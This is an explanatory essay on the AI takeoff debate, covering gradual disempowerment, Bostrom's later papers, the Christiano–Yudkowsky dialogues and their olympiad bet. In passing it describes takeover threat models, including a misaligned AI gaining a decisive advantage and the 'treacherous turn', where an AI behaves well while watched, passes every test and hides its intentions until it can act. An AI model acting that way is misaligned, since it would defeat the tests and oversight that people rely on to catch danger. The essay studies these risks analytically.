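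Jan Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI that works for a state would serve the institution, and the state's leaders might end up merely approving what the AI did. A reader objected that English kings had noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The example therefore doesn't show power being lost unnoticed, but it doesn't support Davidson's optimism either, because those kings knew what was happening and still lost.

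In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, another of the paper's authors identified a more basic disagreement about whether it gets easier or harder for people to cooperate when everyone becomes smarter together. If several states in an arms race had superhuman diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they couldn't take back. The author wasn't certain which would happen.

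### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues on sociological grounds, along with a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both accounts describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that in both, people barely resist as disaster approaches. Past technologies provoked strikes, movements, laws and sometimes violence. He expects AI to do the same, with some people growing attached to AI companions and others rebelling against machines that limit their freedom.

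Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect, as depositors do when they ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. Fear of superhuman AI could therefore transform politics before such AI exists, a break he calls a "social singularity". This might slow or stop AI development, in which case predicting catastrophe would have helped prevent it.

Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. Their main answer is that pressure on one system spreads to the others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use their money to win over governments and the public, which brings them more money. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to become less able to resist, because unions have less leverage when AI can do the work and an automated state can anticipate a revolt. Resistance would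 therefore have its best chance early on, and Jedlička argues that people can organize around their expectations well before the technology arrives. But he also says that the timing of upheavals is hard to predict, that a failed one may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

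## What the argument's proponents conceded

Christiano had argued that people could lose control to AI even if no single system leapt ahead, and others built on his account. Will MacAskill remarked that many of the most prominent people in the field no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. That could have happened in several ways:

- People might have withdrawn a claim because they decided it was wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in 2021, when he retracted his argument that one project could dominate after a slow takeoff.
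- They might have lowered a probability but gone on taking the possibility seriously.
- They might have turned to other subjects without changing their minds.
- New people with different views might have joined the field, while the original proponents believed what they always had.

Only withdrawing a claim or lowering a probability is a concession, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to have done little of either.

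### Bostrom's later papers

Bostrom returned to superintelligence in two papers, neither of which is a retreat, though both are easy to misread as one. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask what governments should aim for if superintelligence is coming this century. They thank Christiano, Drexler, Garfinkel, Grace and Hanson for comments, so Bostrom could have heard the objections. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive.

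| Subject | The book, 2014 | Policy paper, 2018 | Timing paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress | Probable soon after human-level AI | "Plausibly" follows from early superintelligence | Possible after a badly planned pause |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Possible for one project if takeoff is fast enough | Possible in some scenarios | No mention |
| Singleton | A likely use of such an advantage | One way to stabilize a dangerous world | No mention, though one actor might dominate |
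| Catastrophe | Likely | A risk that is not very small | Any risk from 1% to 99%, as an input |

Bostrom and colleagues say in 2018 that they are assuming superintelligence will arrive and won't argue for it. We can therefore infer little from their hedges about how confident they are, even though the table, read from left to right, looks like a steady retreat.

In the takeover argument, a decisive strategic advantage makes a misaligned AI impossible to stop. Bostrom and colleagues also see a protective use for one. Besides misalignment, they worry that superintelligence could help somebody invent a cheap doomsday device, or that rival developers could race and neglect safety. Somebody might then need enough power to restrain everyone else. They therefore suggest that it may be worth preferring a path of development that gives some actor a decisive advantage, to use only if the world needs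 stabilizing, so they had probably not ruled out a project getting that far ahead.

The policy paper discusses worlds with many AI systems at length. For example, countries might compete by dropping protections for digital workers, or digital voters might copy themselves to win elections. The three also claim only that extreme concentration of power is more likely than in ordinary times, not that it is likely. Bostrom's book had a chapter on multipolar outcomes, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

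Bostrom's 2026 paper moves further from the original subject, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it cured aging and everyone kept a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

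Someone who thought a fast takeoff would very likely end in disaster could accept this calculation, so it doesn't show that Bostrom has become less worried. It also doesn't always favor haste. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under his simplest timing model is to wait a little over seven years, by which time the risk is about 10%.

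Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom told critics online that he wouldn't defend the paper's perspective, which counts only the interests of people now alive, as the correct one all things considered. He explains in a note at the top of the online version that he had planned to analyze existential risk too, but left it out because the paper was already so long.

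A few of Bostrom's remarks bear on the takeover argument. In a footnote, he allows that there may be no single moment when somebody launches superintelligence, only a continuous process of advances spread across the economy. Christiano and Drexler would both agree, but Bostrom presents this only as a possibility. He also still worries about an overhang. If governments paused AI while computers and algorithms kept improving, lifting the pause could bring explosive advances, and people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. The worry about an overhang comes from his book, but his critics had pressed him on the value of learning from weaker systems.

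His account of a well-planned pause is harder to reconcile with the book. He imagines developers who have a system capable of AGI but delay full deployment. They make very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months because they can finally study the real system, and progress stays fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Developers couldn't pause like this if the system went from human level to superintelligence within hours.

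His model of safety testing also leaves out the treacherous turn. In the model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. In 2014 he had warned that a dangerous AI might behave well because people were watching, in which case it could pass every test. He hasn't withdrawn that warning, and any simple model has to leave something out. But his practical advice, to move quickly to AGI and then slow down before deploying it, works only if the takeoff is slow enough to interrupt and the tests can reveal whether the system is dangerous.

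Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is currently ahead in AI, and that any lead amounts to a small number of months. This is less of a change than it looks, because in 2014 he had reported similar leads in past technology races and argued that they become decisive only when progress is extremely fast.

The closest thing to a concession is about the last step of the argument. Bostrom now writes that it is "far from certain" that everyone would die if people deployed a misaligned superintelligence, and he cites Grace and Christiano, two of his early critics. This is still consistent with the book, because an existential catastrophe could leave people alive but permanently powerless.

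### MIRI's position in 2018

The reader who explained MIRI's side when Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" was Rob Bensinger, who worked there. He didn't defend Bostrom's definitions. He thought "human-level" was a bad concept, and that "superintelligence" could mean outdoing one person or outdoing all of humanity together. He suggested two thresholds that would matter more:

- Can the AI match an average engineer in at least one messy, real scientific field?
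- Is it strong enough to stop anyone else from deploying a competing AGI?

Bensinger often summed up MIRI's view by saying that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its invention, which could count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Astral Codex Ten's history of the debate suggests that MIRI had not retreated to this view from an earlier prediction of an overnight explosion. When Yudkowsky argued with Hanson in 2008, he already estimated a range from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

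Bensinger thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed more about whether a "proto-AGI" nearly as capable as AGI would come first than about whether takeoff would take months or years. MIRI's disagreement with Hanson was more basic, because Hanson doubted that AGI would be a distinct piece of software that somebody invents at a particular time and place.

If Bensinger was right, a MIRI researcher could accept a takeoff of several years without giving up anything important, and Christiano could accept a very short one. Christiano did accept one, writing in the same discussion that he expected only months between AI that was better than people at everything and the singularity, the point at which progress moves beyond human reach. He didn't think the interval mattered much, because if nobody had solved alignment, people would be dead before it began. Measured from human level, as Bostrom measured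 it, Christiano's takeoff was therefore no slower than the one Bensinger described.

Critics and proponents agreed about more than the labels "slow" and "fast" suggest. Christiano wrote in his essay that using AI to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth," and Drexler thought automated research might have no obvious speed limit. These weren't concessions, since neither had based his case on denying that feedback loop, but they show that it is a misreading to cite either as a skeptic of an intelligence explosion.

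### The 2021 dialogues

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in September 2021, and several other researchers joined them in later discussions. Neither gave up his main position. Christiano still expected a slow takeoff afterward, and still thought there was a substantial chance that he was wrong.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky conceded that AI developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for general ability, and that it should therefore grow along a somewhat different curve in AI than it did in human evolution. He denied that this made smooth progress the most likely outcome. Scott Alexander, who wrote the account, moved further than either debater and concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't be given much weight.

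Christiano withdrew his claim that a takeoff fast enough to fail his output test would have no plausible precedent. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents around the time of the agricultural revolution, when one set of historical estimates shows output doubling without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. Christiano replied that he thought he had been wrong. He was skeptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make them less extreme, but he accepted that an acceleration of that size wouldn't look so crazy.

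He also clarified that he was predicting that AI's performance would grow fairly continuously, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually." This prediction is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky feared, including an AI that hides its intentions until it can act on them.

The participants disagreed about what would count as evidence. Bensinger thought people should judge the first AGI as they should have judged the first atomic bomb, by working out what physics allows rather than by looking at how much difference the first telescope made. Rohin Shah answered that physicists had a reason to expect a jump before they tested a bomb, because it relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. Leaving aside doubts about the method, he thought the historical record might justify a starting estimate as low as 5% for a discontinuity in AI. More case studies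 could hardly have settled the disagreement, because Bensinger's approach makes that record nearly irrelevant.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one thing to bet on, whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his mind. It would suggest that engineering effort and social conditions, rather than the smooth growth of machine learning, limit takeoff. He thought he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit."

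A bit here means a factor of two, since Yudkowsky had considered the result at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Doubling odds of 30 to 70 gives 60 to 70, or 46%, which is close to the figure Christiano named. Had Yudkowsky lost, Christiano's 30% would have fallen only to about 28%, because Christiano had given that result a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it about 84%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two exams of four and a half hours and no internet, and that the company said it had used only general-purpose techniques. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one bettor had promised to concede or claim victory on a credible public announcement.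 A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the terms of the bet but came "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky.

So Yudkowsky had the better forecast, since mathematical ability arrived sooner than Christiano predicted. But Christiano's 50% was a statement in 2022 about what he would probably think, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind in 2025. The medal is also weaker evidence of a sudden jump than he had expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that earlier models had nearly reached this level. In May, for example, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad.

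The same reader said that people tended to confuse AI arriving late with a smooth takeoff, because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The bet tested the date much more directly than the smoothness. Losing it should make Christiano less confident in his forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI nearly as capable will come before the one that matters.

Yudkowsky has not become less alarmed after years of criticism. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. We can infer little from their pessimism about how long they expect takeoff to last.

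### Changed minds and new members

Christiano's essay changed some readers' minds. One wrote that it "caused me to update towards a continuous take-off," mainly because of the section on chimpanzees. This reader had assumed that people who expected a slow takeoff didn't appreciate how powerful AI could become. Another had associated slow takeoff with the idea that ordinary institutions would handle everything, and now found a continuous takeoff at least plausible but was not sure of it.

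The essay moved a third reader the other way, who wrote, "I updated away from continuous take-off." This reader already knew Christiano's view and had expected a careful defense of it to be more convincing. That response is reasonable, because someone who expects strong evidence for a view and gets weaker evidence should become less confident in it, even if the evidence supports it. Christiano answered that people who already knew his views should move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments. He had written the essay partly to draw out a case for fast takeoff that made sense to him, and complained that people believed in fast takeoff for wildly different reasons.

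Another reader later said the essay had significantly shifted a lot of people's opinions. That may well be true, but it is one person's impression, and the other reports come from people who chose to comment on a single forum.

In 2020, Matthew Barnett, who wrote about AI risk on LessWrong, had the impression that more researchers accepted a continuous takeoff than before. Many of those he had talked to doubted that one project would leap ahead of the world before any other team came close, though some still thought a fast takeoff likely. He took this as a sign that the old arguments hadn't been convincing, because people who found them sound would have refined them instead of looking for new ones.

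Daniel Filan pointed out that the field had grown, so different people were now writing. Barnett replied that the newcomers would have used the old arguments too if they had been good. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a researcher who agrees with every page of *Superintelligence* still has little reason to write it again. Another participant noted that a post about a problem Bostrom hadn't discussed isn't evidence against the problems he had. Someone who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute gave a more practical explanation. Research organizations had money and wanted tangible results, so people worked on problems where they could make progress and didn't pursue much of what the book covered.

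As a field grows, its average opinion can change a great deal without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 16 of a field's 20 researchers expect a sudden jump, and then 60 more join, of whom 12 expect one. The share expecting a jump falls from 80% to 35%.

| Group | Researchers | Expect a sudden jump | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| New members | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Whole field | 80 | 28 | 35% |

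The majority view has reversed, although none of the original members have changed their minds. Arguments like Christiano's could have had this effect by giving people who doubted a jump a reason to work on AI safety at all.

None of these accounts drew on a survey that measured the shift. Barnett relied on conversations and published work. Someone would have had to ask the same researchers about takeoff before and after 2018 to tell whether they had changed their minds or new people had joined. Barnett's own shift was also easy to misread. He had first described it as growing optimism, and another participant worried that decision-makers would conclude that the whole problem of AI risk was getting easier. Barnett said he regretted the word. He doubted the traditional arguments but still expected future civilization to end up with values quite different from his own.
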